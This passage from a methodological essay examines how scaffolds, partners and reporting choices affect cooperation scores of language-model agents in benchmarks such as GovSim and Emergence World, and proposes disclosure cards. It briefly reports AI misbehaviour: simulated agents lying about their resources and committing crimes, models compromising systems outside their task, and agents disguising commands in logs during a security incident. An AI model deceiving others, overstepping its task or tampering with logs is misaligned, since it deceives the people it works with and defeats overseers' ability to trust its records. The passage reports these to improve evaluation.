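The other players are a further facet. When every agent is a copy of the same model in the same scaffold, as in GovSim, changing the scaffold changes both the agent and its partners. V_MS then combines how well the scaffold suits the model as a player with how the model responds to partners in that scaffold. Researchers can separate these effects only by varying the partners' scaffold independently. The Concordia Contest suggests that partners matter, since the entry that came first against the organizers' characters came last by Elo against five other strong entries.

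The formula can also include an interaction between models and partners. If the variance between models in how well they suit particular partners is 0.010, and all runs use the same partners, the reliability with five scaffolds and two runs each drops from 0.77 to 0.56. If the researcher instead pairs each scaffold with a different set of partners, and uses the same pairings for every model, the new error term shrinks to 0.002 and the reliability rises to 0.71. This requires no additional runs, but the researcher can no longer separate a scaffold's effect from that of its partners.

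The choice of cooperation score can also create an interaction. Suppose that agents on three models take 9, 11 and 13 tons each per month from GovSim's lake, and that a new scaffold lowers every catch by 2 tons. The first group survives the year under either scaffold. Under the old scaffold, the second group runs out of fish in the fourth month and the third group in the third month. Under the new one, the second group survives the year and the third runs out in the fourth month. V_MS would be zero for catches, which all fell by the same amount, and large for survival time, which changed by very different amounts, even though the order of the models never reversed.

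None of the decompositions above used cooperation scores, but *The Memory Curse* allows a partial calculation because its seven models played the Trust Game at several history lengths. If 2, 10 and 80 visible rounds stand in for three scaffolds, the model accounts for 66% of the variation in the published cooperation rates, the history length accounts for 21%, and their interaction, together with some run-to-run noise, accounts for 13%. A ranking at a single history length has an estimated reliability of 0.75.

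That figure depends heavily on one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which cooperated at least 90% of the time at all three lengths, far more than the others on average. Without it, the reliability falls to 0.36. A benchmark can look reliable because it distinguishes one unusual model, even if it orders the rest poorly. Hardy and colleagues make the related point that frontier models are often so similar that even a well-designed benchmark cannot rank them reliably. A reliability figure therefore applies to a particular set of models and must be estimated again when the set changes.

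The Trust Game calculation is only a rough guide to scaffold effects. History length is one setting and arguably belongs to the game rather than the scaffold. The interaction could be larger for complete scaffolds, which differ in many more ways, or smaller, because few designers would choose history lengths as far apart as 2 and 80 rounds.

### Are the scaffolds a sample of anything?

Dividing V_MS by s assumes that the scaffolds are independent random draws from a population and that the researcher wants to generalize to it. Both assumptions are questionable. Hardy and colleagues describe scaffolds as "selected artifacts" that developers often build together with the benchmark. In their data, each benchmark typically has a general-purpose scaffold and one or two made for it, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has defined a distance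 between scaffolds, so the measured variance depends on which ones a researcher happens to include.

The resulting error can be in either direction. Five scaffolds derived from the same code probably share design choices, such as how they word the rules or select memories. If they amount to only two independent designs, the reliability in the example is closer to 0.66 than to 0.77, and the estimate of V_MS is probably too low as well. Scaffolds chosen for contrast, like the minimal and full ones in the coding grid, may exaggerate the variation users would see in practice.

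One option is to give up the broader claim and treat the scaffolds as fixed. A statement such as "Model A cooperated more than Model B on average across these five scaffolds" does not depend on a wider population of scaffolds, so run-to-run noise is its only source of error. With the invented values, its reliability is 0.88. That is a good result for someone who uses one of the five scaffolds, but it gives no assurance that the ranking would hold on a sixth.

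A researcher who wants to make the broader claim can at least test it by leaving out one scaffold, ranking the models by their results in the others, and checking how well that ranking predicts the order in the one left out. Repeating this for each scaffold would show whether the result depends on a single unusual design. The test is stricter if different teams wrote the scaffolds.

Researchers can also define a population of scaffolds first and then sample from it. The 25 final entries in the Concordia Contest would be a usable population because they all run in the same environments and the organizers ran them under the same limits. Five entries drawn at random, each run with several models, would support a claim about the other 20. The claim would not automatically extend to scaffolds outside the contest, which may be less alike.

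## Comparing cooperation scores across models and studies

A team comparing models on cooperation can run them all in one scaffold, give each model its own, or run every model in several scaffolds and report the spread of scores. Researchers disagree about which of these is fair, but much of the disagreement disappears once they say what they are comparing.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, ask evaluators to make two choices before running an evaluation. The *candidate boundary* determines whether models or complete model–scaffold systems are being compared. The *condition policy* determines whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies over a set chosen in advance. If two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark using the same scaffold, the gap supports a comparison of the models within that scaffold, but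 if each model ran in an agent built around it, the gap supports a comparison of the agents.

The winner can also depend on the policy, even with the same data. In the earlier invented example of an interaction, model A scored 0.60 in scaffold X and 0.80 in scaffold Y, while model C scored 0.40 and 0.90. A wins if both models run in X, but C wins if each runs in its better scaffold. Reporting the spread shows that C depends more on the scaffold, so someone who can't choose the scaffold might prefer A.

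### What each policy can support

Using a shared scaffold helps researchers attribute differences in cooperation scores to the models. In a long run, a small difference in how the scaffold stores memories or reads replies can change everything that follows, so a gap between models means little unless the scaffold does both the same way for each model. Zhu and colleagues compare this with testing two wings in a wind tunnel, where the results are valid for the airflow tested. GovSim and other single-scaffold benchmarks can therefore show at most that one model cooperated more than another in the benchmark's configuration.

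Models can be tested under different conditions even when the code is the same. A provider's content filter can reject a prompt before it reaches the model, and in a fishing game the scaffold's default harvest might then be recorded as the model's choice. An open-weight model can also produce different outputs from identical input when run on different serving software.

A shared scaffold can also favor one model if its designers refined the prompts while testing on that model. Zhu and colleagues accept that no reference scaffold is neutral and ask only that evaluators apply it consistently and describe it. They advise against using a commercial agent built around one model as the reference scaffold, because the test may then measure how well the other models fit that agent.

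People who prefer to give each model its own scaffold point out that users deploy complete agents, and that a fixed scaffold gives no credit for better memory or planning. This policy supports claims about systems under common external rules, such as the same game, scoring and computing budget. Zhu and colleagues compare this to Formula 1, where lap time depends on the car, driver, tires and strategy, so even a fair race doesn't show who has the best engine.

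The policy is particularly weak for cooperation benchmarks. On a coding benchmark, a scaffold that does some of the model's work still produces working code, which is what the user wants. In a fishing game, a team could write a scaffold that cuts every catch above 10 tons down to 10. The lake's fish would then survive with any model, and the team could fairly say that its system conserves fish, but the score would not measure the model's restraint. Unequal effort causes a similar problem, because a developer who spends months on tuning may score higher than one who spends a day, even if the second developer's model is more cooperative.

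Running a model with several scaffolds tests whether a result holds when the scaffold changes. The finding can be reported as a range, such as "across these scaffolds, the model's score ranged from 0.40 to 0.90". Zhu and colleagues call this robustness and point out that it depends on the candidate boundary, meaning what counts as part of the system being tested. Changing the prompt tests robustness if the candidate is the model alone, but it creates a different candidate if the prompt is part of the system.

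The range of a model's scores across scaffolds is easy to misread because it tends to widen as researchers add scaffolds. Suppose a model has the same true score in every scaffold, and chance gives each measured average a standard deviation of 0.055. The expected gap between its highest and lowest scores is about 0.06 with two scaffolds and 0.13 with five. One badly written scaffold can also widen the range considerably. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the score for each scaffold with its run-to-run error, though no set of scaffolds can cover every future use.

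Zhu and colleagues would rank models and systems separately and report robustness within each ranking. That seems right for cooperation too, because a buyer and a researcher studying dispositions need different evidence. A researcher who can test only one scaffold should use it for every model and name it in the claim.

### Five worlds with one scaffold

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) used a shared scaffold to run five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for an unusually long 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules, starting resources and tools were the same in all five towns.

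The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, many of which work only in particular places. Agents can search a record of past events, keep a diary and label their relationships with others. They can pass proposals with 70% of the vote. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or if the others vote to remove it. The rules prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

The table shows results for the single-model towns. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. A tool is in common use if at least three agents used it, and a deception is confirmed if the simulation's records contradict what the agent said.

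| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes, share of actions | Tools in common use | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 72.6% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 76.9% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 56.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 0 |

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. All of Grok's agents died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes but never voted, and they also died out. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

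Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't give the number in their account of the setup. The published figures come from one representative run per town. The researchers report that the exact values varied between runs while the general character of each town stayed the same.

The missing number matters. Suppose every run with Claude ended with survivors and every run with Grok ended with none. With three runs of each, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10, so chance would remain a plausible explanation. With five runs of each, p falls to 0.008. (A town of ten agents still counts as one run.)

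If the repeated runs agreed as described, they are good evidence that changing the model changed the outcome in this scaffold, since the model was the only planned difference. They don't show that the models would behave this way in other scaffolds. GPT-5-mini's agents may have died because they couldn't work out how to survive. They had to discover many tools by moving around the town, and few tools came into common use, though early deaths also left less time for exploring. A scaffold that listed every useful tool at the start might have kept them alive. With only one scaffold, nobody can separate a model's general tendency from how well it suits that scaffold.

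When defining the crime measure, Akkil and colleagues attribute a high count under identical rules to the model. In their limitations section, however, they decline to rank the models or make causal claims about them, which fits the study's design better.

The deception counts also need adjusting for how long the agents lived. In most of Claude's 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits left and asked others for some while still holding its own. Grok's ten agents had only four cases, but they all died within four days, so they lived for at most 40 agent-days, compared with 150 for Claude's. Claude's raw count is more than four times Grok's, but the rates are nearly the same, at 0.12 deceptions per agent-day for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok.

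In the mixed town, Grok's agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbors restrained them. That is plausible, but each town has only one published run, and the all-Grok town collapsed in four days. Agents running the same model also differed widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the third committed three and had a lower crime rate than one of the Grok agents. With so few agents per model, individual roles and relationships could account for much of the pattern.

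### What the GovSim studies changed

Comparing results from separate studies is harder still, even when they use the same game. GovSim is a good example because several groups have reused it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, then tested new models and scenarios. *Theory of Scene* tests whether agents can coordinate without talking, so its version of the fishery has no discussion and no universalization sentence. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the discussion but added a passage to the system prompt describing the agents' relationships, such as trust or distrust.

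| Study | Agents | Record of the past | Discussion | Temperature | Runs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GovSim | 5 | Selected memories and notes | Yes | 0 | 5 | Months survived; gain per agent, up to 120 |
| Curvo and colleagues | 5 | As in the original | Yes | Original settings | 3 for the replication | As in the original |
| *Theory of Scene* | 5 | All past harvests | No | 0.7 | 50 per scenario | Share of 12 rounds survived; gain summed over agents, up to 600 |
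| Shen and colleagues | 3 or 5 | Task history, handled alike in matched conditions | Yes | 0.8 | 5 per condition | Original measures and a weighted overall score |

The original results and the replication are directly comparable. All eight models passed or failed as before, and GPT-4o's agents caught 71.3 tons each, compared with 71.4 in the original. GPT-4-turbo's average rose from 108.8 tons to 120.0, so a score can change by 11 tons even in a close replication. All three of the new GPT-4-turbo runs reached 120.0, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed that another team had measured a different average.

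DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Curvo and colleagues added, survived the full year and caught 119.4 tons per agent. Readers can add it to the original table as another model that sustains the lake, but its rank relative to GPT-4-turbo depends on which study's GPT-4-turbo score they use.

The two models also responded differently to an overfishing partner. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group survived all twelve months in every run. With four GPT-4-turbo agents instead, the group survived 3.7 months on average. These results come from very few runs, but they show that testing each model only with copies of itself can miss a large difference.

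Changing the story can affect scores as much as changing the partners. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where agents have to take out trash before it piles up, but kept the mathematics the same. GPT-4o-mini's survival time rose from one month to twelve, and Llama-3-8B's rose from two to twelve. The researchers suggest that the models are averse to loss. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to name large numbers, which would make them fail the fishery test by taking too many fish and pass the house test by taking out more trash. The trash results therefore shouldn't go in the same column as the fishery results.

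*Theory of Scene* uses terms from the original benchmark for different measures. Its survival of 46.5% means that the average game lasted 5.6 of the 12 rounds, whereas a survival rate of 46% in the original benchmark would mean that nearly half the runs lasted all year. Its total gain is the sum of all five agents' catches, so 550 corresponds to 110 per agent on the original scale. Converting the scores makes only the units comparable, because the studies still differ in their models, temperature, record of past harvests and whether the agents hold discussions.

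The study also provides rare evidence of how much a scaffold can change cooperation when the model stays the same. Every agent ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and only the instructions on how to reason changed. Survival across the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios averaged 26.5% when agents simply reasoned about the situation and chose the most useful action, 16.4% with a method that prompts agents to infer one another's intentions, and 85.2% with the paper's own method. Average survival thus ranged from about 2 to about 10 months.

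The winning method prompts agents to recognize when they compete for a resource and to divide it into shares. Like the universalization sentence, this prompt may partly prescribe restraint, but the gain is still strong evidence that a single GovSim figure for this model would be misleading. If another study reported six months for a different model, Qwen could look better or worse than that model, depending on which instructions produced the Qwen score.

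The three-agent games of Shen and colleagues should also stay separate from the others. Each agent can safely take 16.7 tons a month when three share the usual lake, but only 10 when five do. A model that always takes 12 tons would therefore preserve the lake with three agents and empty it with five. The five-agent games with no relational text are closer to the original, but they use newer models and a temperature of 0.8.

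### The error in a cross-study comparison

A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty a second scaffold adds. It reuses the invented values from the earlier reliability example: a variance of 0.015 for the interaction between model and scaffold, and a run error of 0.003 in each model's average over ten runs. It also assumes a variance of 0.025 for the scaffold's main effect.

If two models run in the same scaffold, the main effect cancels, and the standard error of the difference is

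√(2 × (0.015 + 0.003)) ≈ 0.19.

If the models come from two studies with independent scaffolds, the main effects no longer cancel:

√(2 × (0.025 + 0.015 + 0.003)) ≈ 0.29.

Suppose one study reports 0.70 for model A and another reports 0.45 for model B. The difference is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.82. If both models had run in the same scaffold, the interval would be −0.12 to 0.62, which still includes zero. For a claim limited to that scaffold, the only error is run error, and the interval is 0.10 to 0.40.

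More runs would hardly improve the cross-study comparison, because its standard error would be 0.28 even with unlimited runs in both studies. In the earlier example, the models' true scores had a variance of 0.020, so the true difference between two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of 0.20. The error from comparing across studies is therefore larger than the typical difference between models. If all the scores are roughly normal, a cross-study comparison puts about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 76% for a comparison in a shared scaffold and 50% for a coin toss.

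The error in real comparisons could be smaller or larger than the calculated error. Studies that reuse GovSim's code share many scaffold choices, which would reduce the error. They may also differ in temperature, number of agents and scoring, which the calculation leaves out and which could increase it.

### Anchor models

The most direct fix is to run model B in model A's scaffold, which reduces the standard error in the example from 0.29 to 0.19. This may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn the model, or impractical if the aim is to connect two long tables of results. In either case, researchers can use an anchor, a model they run in both setups.

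If each study subtracts the anchor's score from its own model's score, the scaffolds' main effects cancel, but the anchor adds its own interaction with each scaffold and its own run error. The standard error becomes √(4 × (0.015 + 0.003)), or about 0.27, which is barely an improvement. Averaging three anchors reduces it to about 0.22, and no number of anchors can bring it below 0.19. If the two scaffolds had differed little in their main effects, subtracting a single anchor would have made the comparison worse.

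Anchors are more useful for checking whether two sets of results can be linked. When a benchmark changes, Zhu and colleagues recommend running several of the same models as anchors in the old and new versions, on the same tasks where possible. If all the scores move by about the same amount and the order stays the same, the maintainers can present the two versions as one series. If some models move much more than others, the results should stay separate. Anchors also can't separate a model's contribution to a score from that of the rest of the system.

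The choice of anchor matters because a model at the top or bottom of the scale may not reveal a shift. Six of the eight models that Curvo and colleagues reran emptied the lake within two months, and the other two survived the full year. A moderately harder or easier setup might have left all eight survival times unchanged. GPT-4o's catch of 71 tons is more informative because it could rise or fall.

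Rerunning an anchor is often affordable. At January 2025 prices, Curvo and colleagues paid an average of $2.40 for a GovSim run with GPT-4o and $6.60 for one with GPT-4-turbo, so ten runs would have cost $24 or $66. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight anchor, but researchers need to run it with the same serving software each time.

### Contrasts and meta-analysis

Researchers can also compare the effects measured within each study instead of the raw scores. The original GovSim study and the replication both ran models with and without the universalization sentence. Adding the sentence increased survival by 11 months for Claude-3 Haiku in the original. In the replication, it increased survival by 11 months for GPT-3.5 and 10 months for Llama-3-8B, but did not increase it for Llama-2-7B. Anything that raises or lowers survival equally in both conditions of a study does not affect these differences.

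Contrasts can still mislead when a measure reaches its limit. In the replication, GPT-4o's agents already survived all twelve months without the sentence, so adding it couldn't improve their survival, but it raised their catch from 71.3 to 115.9 tons each. A summary based on survival alone would group GPT-4o with Llama-2-7B as a model the sentence didn't affect.

The measured effect of relational text also depends on the baseline. In their three-agent games, Shen and colleagues compared fully positive relations with fully negative ones for four models and three kinds of relation. The positive version did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with 95% intervals entirely above zero. Compared with no relational text, positive relations helped some models and harmed others in the five-agent games. Telling agents that all their relations were neutral also produced different results from not mentioning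 relations. Two studies could therefore both report "the effect of positive relations" and disagree because one used negative relations as the baseline and the other used no relational text.

With enough studies, a meta-analysis could estimate how these choices affect the results. Researchers would collect the same contrast from each study, weight it by its precision, and record features of the scaffold as *moderators*, variables that may explain why the effect varies between studies. Useful moderators for GovSim would include discussion, the form of memory, the request for reasoning and the temperature. Contrasts from the same study share a scaffold, so the analysis should group them instead of counting each as independent evidence.

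The existing GovSim studies are too few, and differ in too many ways at once, for a meta-analysis to separate the effects of individual features. A common rule of thumb is at least ten studies per moderator. In the table above, the only study without discussion is also the only one with a temperature of 0.7 and a full record of past harvests. If its effects differed from the others', a meta-analysis could not determine which of these features was responsible. Ablations within a single study provide much better evidence of each feature's effect.

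## What a reported configuration should contain

Readers need to know the configuration behind two cooperation scores to compare them, but benchmark papers often omit much of it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to reconcile two results that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell whether the results were comparable.

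They then audited the papers behind twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of these test agents. The other four are static, meaning that the model answers questions or writes short programs without using tools. A single auditor scored each paper 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on five fields:

- Benchmark identity covers the version, the subset of tasks and the grader.
- Harness specification covers the scaffold's version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment.
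- Inference settings cover the model, the sampling method, the number of attempts and the date.
- Cost covers tokens, time or money.
- Failure breakdown covers how often each kind of failure occurred.

The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully specified its scaffold and environment. Without the harness field, which does not apply to static benchmarks, the agent average would be 0.36, so that field does not lower the average as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The gap comes from the fields for cost, benchmark identity and failure breakdown.

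This was a small pilot, and its twelve famous papers are not a representative sample. None of the twelve benchmarks measures cooperation. For two papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository. Changing three of the agent scores by half a point would move the average by less than 0.04, so a few judgment calls cannot explain the gap. A low score shows only that information is missing, and the experiment itself may have been careful.

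A review in *ODD+LLM* is more relevant to cooperation because it covers 28 simulations with language-model agents, including GovSim. It records whether an independent programmer could determine each detail from the paper and its linked materials or would have to guess. No paper fully specified its main model call. Of the 27 papers it could score on these points, 23 gave no retry policy and 25 did not report how often replies failed. GovSim left 20 choices open, compared with an average of 25. This review also relied on one person's scoring.

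### Existing proposals

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the three-by-three coding grid, propose a Harness Card to accompany every agent benchmark score. It has seven layers:

| Layer | What the card records |
|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, sandbox, network access, time and step limits |
| Tool | Available tools, their descriptions and the format of error messages |
| Context | Size limit, summarization, retrieval and persistent memory |
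| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule, delegation and rollback |
| Observability | Logs, traces and checkpoints |
| Verification | Output parser, self-checks and anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects and points of human approval |

The example describes the most elaborate scaffold in the grid. The seven-line version lists a context limit of 32,000 tokens, summarization of old steps, and three retries. Readers learn that the scaffold rejected empty answers only from the full specification, which has 25 rows. Neither version includes the prompt that produced the summaries. This omission matters more in a social dilemma, where a summary can leave out a betrayal.

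*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which mainly assesses benchmarks rather than individual runs. The first two of its three parts cover whether the tasks require the ability being tested and whether the scoring detects success. The third has 13 reporting items, including open data and code, a clear statement of what the benchmark measures, the likely effect of known flaws, statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper assesses, eight were reported without acknowledgement of their weaknesses, and none met every reporting item.

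A cooperation benchmark should report the score of an agent that does nothing, so that readers can see how much of a good result requires no decisions. In τ-bench, such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some customer requests are impossible and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. Similarly, if a fishing game records an empty reply as a harvest of zero, agents that write nothing will keep the lake fully stocked.

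In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide a shared program instead of a form. It runs agents on different benchmarks and records every model call and its cost. They used it to run 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, and released all the logs. A developer can connect a scaffold by providing one function that takes a task and returns the answers. This works for separate tasks, but a fishing game would also need common rules for turns and messages, like those Concordia supplied for its contest.

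The leaderboard has the clearest record of adoption. It is the official leaderboard for two of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, and Hardy and colleagues used its results for their reliability estimates. At least two 2026 benchmarks include self-assessments against the checklist. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, claims to meet all the relevant criteria, and *Automating ML for Science* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks a human baseline. No published benchmark seems to have used the Harness Card yet, apart from its authors' own example.

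*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out separate criteria for social simulations, including whether agents really interact, whether they keep memory and whether the prompts steer them toward the behavior under study. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI providers, evaluators, consumers, regulators and funders, used these principles to audit itself. It discloses the fixed order in which the actors move and what each can remember. A cooperation benchmark should also report both.

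### Fields for a cooperation benchmark

None of these proposals covers everything that can change a cooperation score. The fields below draw partly on *ODD+LLM* and partly on the scaffold effects described above. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| What to report | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| Visible history, with the summarizer's prompt and model | Did an agent forgive a betrayal, or did the betrayal never reach its prompt? |
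| Full persona text and the schedule of reminders | Did the model restrain itself, or did the prompt keep telling it to? |
| Turn order and message limits | Did an agent break an agreement, or did it never get a chance to speak? |
| Retry rule and default action, with the number of uses | Was a catch of zero a choice or an unreadable reply? |
| Resets and human interventions, with their timing and text | Did the group recover by itself or with help? |
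| Excluded runs, with reasons | Is the survival rate high because failed runs are missing? |
| Model, scaffold and persona of every co-player | Did the model cooperate with copies of itself or with different partners? |
| Model and prompt that run the simulation, if any | Did the agents act differently, or did the simulation judge the same action differently? |

The last field matters when actions are free text. In Concordia, a "game master" determines what the agents' actions achieve, usually by calling a language model. If the game master in one study treats a vague promise as a binding agreement and the game master in another does not, identical agents can get different scores.

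*ODD+LLM* recommends a separate record for each model role and each point where the program calls a model. To save work, authors can document the main decision in full and only list the other calls. But in games like GovSim, the separate calls that write the agents' memories should also get full records.

Authors should also attach the complete prompts, because they may not know which detail matters. *ODD+LLM* demonstrates this with a published naming game, a coordination game in which 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose one of two letters. A match earns 100 points, and a mismatch loses 50. The original prompt told the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. In a reimplementation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the group settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, the group chose M in all 20 runs and settled about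 three times as fast.

The other six variants changed choices such as the memory format, how agents were paired and the failure rule for unreadable replies. Their results ranged from 6 to 11 runs out of 20, which is within the noise. The failure rule made no difference, probably because fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable. A card that listed the memory length and retry policy but only summarized the prompt would therefore have omitted the prompt's exact wording, the one choice with a clear effect. The number of default actions belongs next to the failure rule because it shows how often the rule was applied.

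A description written at the start of a run may become wrong as the run proceeds. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes recording the configuration at the start and end of a run, along with every important change in between. *MICROVERSE* would need this because its agents rewrite their own profiles. In a simulation with fixed personas and no interventions, the starting record is enough.

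### An example card

The following card describes an invented experiment with GovSim's fishery rules. The attachments would contain the full prompts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Survival of this model–scaffold system over 12 months |
| Model | Open-weight model A, exact version and serving software attached; temperature 0.7; run on March 3–9 |
| Scaffold | Version 1.2, with a fixed copy of the software environment |
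| Visible history | Last 3 months in full; older months in a summary of up to 200 words, written by model A |
| Persona and reminders | One prose paragraph, repeated every third month |
| Turns and messages | Simultaneous harvests; random speaking order; at most 10 messages of 80 words a month |
| Retries and default | Two retries asking for a number only, then a harvest of 0 tons; default used in 18 of 1,980 harvests, in 11 runs |
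| Resets and interventions | None |
| Excluded runs | 2 of 42, both after lost connections; decided before anyone saw the scores |
| Co-players | Four copies of model A in the same scaffold |
| Simulation model | None; ordinary code updates the stock and announces the catches |
| Average cost | 700,000 input and 130,000 output tokens per run |
| **Results** | **Survived 28 of 40 runs (70%, 95% interval 55–82%). Ablation range: 45% without reminders to 75% with the full record instead of summaries. Across three scaffolds: 30%, 55% and 70%. Each figure comes from 40 runs.** |

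A reader can use this card to test how fragile the result is. If both excluded runs had collapsed, the survival rate would be 67%, and if both had survived, it would be 71%, so the exclusions hardly matter. The default harvest could matter more. In the worst case, all 11 runs that used it survived only because of it, and the survival rate without it would be 17 out of 40, or about 43%. The authors would need to check those runs before crediting the agents with restraint.

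The results line also shows that the headline figure comes from the best of the three scaffolds. A paper that reported only "70% survival" could be accurate and still give readers too favorable an impression of the model. Model A's score varies by 40 points across scaffolds, so readers also have no basis for ranking it above a model that scored 60% in another study.

### Objections to disclosure

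Companies may refuse to publish a scaffold because its prompts and memory methods give them a commercial advantage. Gertler and colleagues suggest that they publish a structured description and replace the private parts with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Auditors with permission could inspect the originals. This has worked to some extent for software supply chains, where companies list a product's components without releasing all of its code.

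A hash lets outsiders confirm that two runs used the same persona, but not see whether the persona told the agent to be generous. That may be acceptable to someone buying the complete system, but the text is too important to leave hidden when the claim is about the model's disposition. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary OpenAI result in which the measured tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise systems outside their task could be more than a hundred times lower with the production scaffold and system prompt than in a research setup. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, but it suggests how much a private scaffold can contribute to apparently good conduct.

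Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a hosted model's weights without notice while keeping the same name, and that services that route requests to other providers may serve versions with different numerical precision. A card should therefore give the run dates, the exact model version and any build identifier the provider returns. None of the 28 simulations in the *ODD+LLM* review reported such an identifier. Readers can use these details to see that a model may have changed, but not to recover the old version, which is a good reason to include at least one open-weight model.

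Authors also tend to fill in long forms carelessly. They may copy last year's card, tick every item or describe what the scaffold was meant to do. The best remedy is to have the program fill in as much as possible. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer patches of about 30 lines for two open-source agents that write a configuration file after each run, but their checking script tests only the format and would accept a temperature of 999. A program can easily count retries and default actions, but people may intervene or exclude runs outside it, so someone has to record those events, preferably before seeing the scores.

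Results can still be confounded when the card is complete, though some authors might treat a completed card as permission to compare them. If model A had reminders and model B did not, disclosing this does not reveal how B would have behaved with them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require a shared scaffold or a grid of models and scaffolds. The card helps by showing which experiment is missing. If two configurations differ only in their reminders, one additional condition may be enough to compare the models, but if they differ in eight ways, researchers would need to run both models again in the same scaffold.

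### What cards, code and logs are good for

An accurate card is enough to judge whether two scores are roughly comparable. Released code lets other researchers check how the scaffold works, repeat the experiment and remove components. It can also expose details that the authors did not think to mention, such as a parser that takes the first "A" in a sentence as the agent's move. But the code has to come with the exact software environment. In the audit of twelve papers, none of the agent benchmarks identified its environment by a digest, an identifier computed from the exact contents. Several used tags, labels that can later point to different contents.

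Readers need full logs to see what happened in the published games, because running the code again produces new ones. The logs should contain every prompt, reply, parsed action and change of state. With these, readers can count the default harvests, compare a summary with the events it describes, or recalculate the score with the excluded runs added back. The logs must also contain temporary messages, such as the interventions that Leins and colleagues left out of their transcripts.

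Logs can reveal faults that neither the score nor a short description would show. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search theirs and discovered that the few-shot scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark itself. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results. (The small τ-bench comparison discussed earlier included a few-shot scaffold too, although it used retail tasks and the leaderboard used airline tasks.)

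Log volume should not be a serious obstacle. At GovSim's estimated usage, 40 full runs would produce about 32 million tokens of logs, compared with the 2.5 billion that Kapoor and colleagues released. Logs can be unreliable if agents have access to them. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident in which about 7% of the examined transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised. Agents in most cooperation games cannot access the logs, but a benchmark that lets agents run code should keep its logs where the agents cannot write.

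Even complete and accurate logs cover only the configuration that ran, so they cannot replace an ablation.
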